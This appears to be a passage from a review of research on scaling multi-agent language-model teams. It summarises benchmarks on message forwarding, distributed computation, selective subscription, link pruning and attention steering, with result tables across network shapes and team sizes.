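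Scoring also affects the comparison between tasks. Orogat and colleagues report that sparse networks cope well when agents need to know only about their neighbours. In the colouring task, where neighbours must choose different groups, sparse networks of 100 agents scored between 0.81 and 0.98. But colouring earned partial credit while consensus was scored as pass or fail, and a team that got 98% of a colouring right would have failed under the consensus rule.

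### Forwarding messages over many hops

Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026), in *CypherMAS*, removed the need to agree on a strategy and tested only whether agents pass messages on correctly. Each agent holds an encrypted message that only one other agent can decrypt. The holder knows which agent that is and can see a map of the network. It has to send the message there through its neighbours and get the decrypted text back the same way. All the agents do this at once, so each also forwards and decrypts messages for others.

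Because the shortest routes are known, the researchers could calculate the fewest messages needed to complete the task. They placed each decoder as far as possible from the agent that needed it. In a star, every message passes through one hub. In a bipartite network, the agents form two groups and can write only to members of the other group. In both networks, any two agents are at most two hops apart. The table shows the share of agents that recovered their own text, averaged over three runs, for seven of the eleven models.

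| 25 agents, fixed message format | Chain | Ring | Star | Bipartite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 91% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma4-31B | 85% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36% | 57% | 100% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5% | 0% | 8% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3% | 0% | 12% | 5% |
| Fewest messages needed | 624 | 600 | 96 | 100 |

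For the five stronger models in the table, distance was the main obstacle, and using two-hop networks removed it. The two weakest failed everywhere, so distance was not their problem. The smallest model mostly repeated the same messages. The gpt-oss models couldn't send several messages in one step, so when several requests arrived together they answered one and dropped the rest.

The message format mattered too. Qwen3.8-27B's success on the chain rose from 55% to 96% when agents could write freely instead of filling in fixed fields. In the fixed format, GLM-5.2 duplicated 45% of its messages on the chain and used twice the minimum number. It needed fewer than half as many messages when it could write freely. Other models sent more messages in free text, so neither format was better for all of them.

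Larger chains would be harder even for capable models. On average, a request and its reply take about 25 messages in a chain of 25 agents and 100 in a chain of 100. If the chance of losing a message at each hop stayed the same, a model that succeeds 85% of the time with 25 agents would succeed 52% of the time with 100. A chain of 100 would also need at least 10,000 messages in total, compared with 396 for a star of the same size.

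But in a star the hub must receive 2N − 2 messages, or 198 with 100 agents, and in a bipartite network each agent must be able to contact about half the team. Every agent in the test also already knows which teammate to ask, whereas real teams have to work that out.

### Gathering information without combining it

Even when the right information arrives, agents may not use it correctly. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for 30 computing problems evenly among 2 to 100 agents, which had to find the answer together. The agents chose whom to contact and what to say. Depending on the run, they communicated by direct messages, broadcasts or shared files.

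The problems have three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, such as finding the largest number, each agent can reduce its data to a short partial result. In the middle level, agents mainly need data from their neighbours in a sequence. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, any agent's data may affect any part of the answer, and every agent has to give the complete result. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three open-weight models.

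| | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, easiest level | 85% | 69% | 38% | 41% |
| Correct, middle level | 62% | 28% | 17% | 14% |
| Correct, hardest level | 36% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Messages sent per agent, all levels | 3 | 11 | 12 | 14 |

The last row follows from the researchers' measure of how densely agents communicated. Each agent sent about as many messages in groups of 100 as in groups of 10, although nobody had told the agents to limit their traffic. In the hardest problems, each agent needs to know about everyone's data, so this roughly constant number of messages could not have been enough unless the messages grew longer.

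The agents also chose sensible networks. When 20 agents looked for the largest number, nearly all of them reported to agent 0, which acted much like the foreman robot. In sorting problems, however, such a leader made results worse because it had to process everything.

The most common failure was answering too early, which happened in 37% of the runs that the researchers analysed. For example, one agent in a team of 100 contacted only 28 others and answered 208 when the correct answer was 114. In 30% of runs, agents gave conflicting answers, and in 29% an agent had all the data but calculated incorrectly. These categories overlap.

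Coordination is only part of the reason larger teams did worse. The total amount of data grew with the team, so the problems also got longer. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave all the data to a single agent. On the easiest problems, one gpt-oss-120b agent was right 97% of the time with the data for two agents and 20% with the data for 100. Teams of two and 100 agents using the same model scored 82% and 10%. The team of 100 did half as well as the single agent, but the single agent's accuracy fell by a similar amount as the data grew.

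### Sending messages only to agents that need them

*Semantic Fusion* (Zaichyk, 2026) proposes that agents share a structured memory and that each subscribes only to the topics it needs, so an agent in charge of the storeroom would never have to read about the loading bay. When one agent changes an entry, the system checks the change against a set of rules and notifies the agents whose topics include that entry. The notification contains only the entry's identifier, and interested agents then fetch the full update.

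The number of deliveries per update depends on how many agents are interested, not on the size of the team. Zaichyk tested this with 200 simulated agents, each subscribed to a random share f of the topics. Each update took about 200f + 1 deliveries, counting the sender. With f = 0.1, that is 21 deliveries, compared with 201 for a broadcast. The test counted subscribers and ran no language models, so it confirms the arithmetic but not that a team would perform as well with fewer messages.

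If f stays fixed, the reduction is only a constant proportion, as with gates that open 10% of the time. The load on each agent stays bounded only if the number of subscribers per topic and the number of topics each agent follows both stay bounded as the team grows. With narrow subscriptions, an agent that misses an update also takes longer to catch up, because fewer later updates concern it.

Another approach removes links or agents that add little. Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance*, compared two such methods, AgentPrune and AgentDropout, using a small 4-billion-parameter model. AgentDropout improved results on three of five question sets and worsened them on two when the teams were fully connected. Accuracy rose from 61.0% to 69.8% on a test of general reasoning but fell from 83.8% to 81.2% on competition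 mathematics. It improved results on all five sets when the teams were arranged in layers. Cutting links can therefore improve answers as well as reduce communication, though it sometimes discards information that a later step needed.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, AGENT-RADAR, keeps every message but directs the model's attention to the sentences most likely to matter. A sentence's score is

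similarity to the current question × λₛ^(hops − 1) × λₜ^(age),

where both λ values lie between 0 and 1. Sentences from distant agents or earlier rounds therefore count for less. In the fully connected teams, this raised general-reasoning accuracy to 69.4% and mathematics to 87.6%, and it also improved the other three question sets. Simply copying the selected sentences into the prompt worked much less well. Since the gains come from what agents do with a transcript they already have, dilution evidently harms language-model teams. But AGENT-RADAR leaves the transcript at full length, so the number of tokens each agent reads still grows with the team.

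A language model can also choose the links between agents. In *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026), a model reads a description of what each agent observes and produces a table of which agents should coordinate. One query per episode was enough. The prompt grows in proportion to N and the table in proportion to N², and the paper describes the delay as manageable for up to about ten agents. For larger teams, the paper suggests grouping agents first, much as SCoUT does in training.

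### Small teams that stop improving, and large simulations

Tests on more ordinary tasks use far fewer agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared several ways of organising teams of up to nine agents and found that communication overhead grew faster than the number of agents. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on 16 research tasks. Larger teams always cost more and generally did better, but with one model, Qwen3-32B, a team of three outperformed a team of five.

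Zhang and colleagues saw a similar peak in debates, where agents read one another's answers and revise their own. On a set of multi-step reasoning questions, performance was best with four agents and declined with more. With AGENT-RADAR, performance peaked at five.

These peaks show that adding an agent can distract a team more than it helps. The peaks depend on the model, the task and how agents use the transcript, so they don't establish a fixed limit on team size. If a question needs only a few independent opinions, a sixth agent has little to contribute even if its messages don't distract the others. A team of 100 makes more sense when the work divides into 100 parts.

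Simulations of social networks are much larger. *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation* (2026) uses the network's structure to run a simulation with fewer tokens than simulating every person in full. It still saved tokens with up to 10,000 agents, and in large networks its results stayed close to those of full simulations. But these agents only have to imitate how a population behaves. They have no shared task that fails when one of them misses a message, so a method can skip much of the individual detail if it reproduces the overall pattern.
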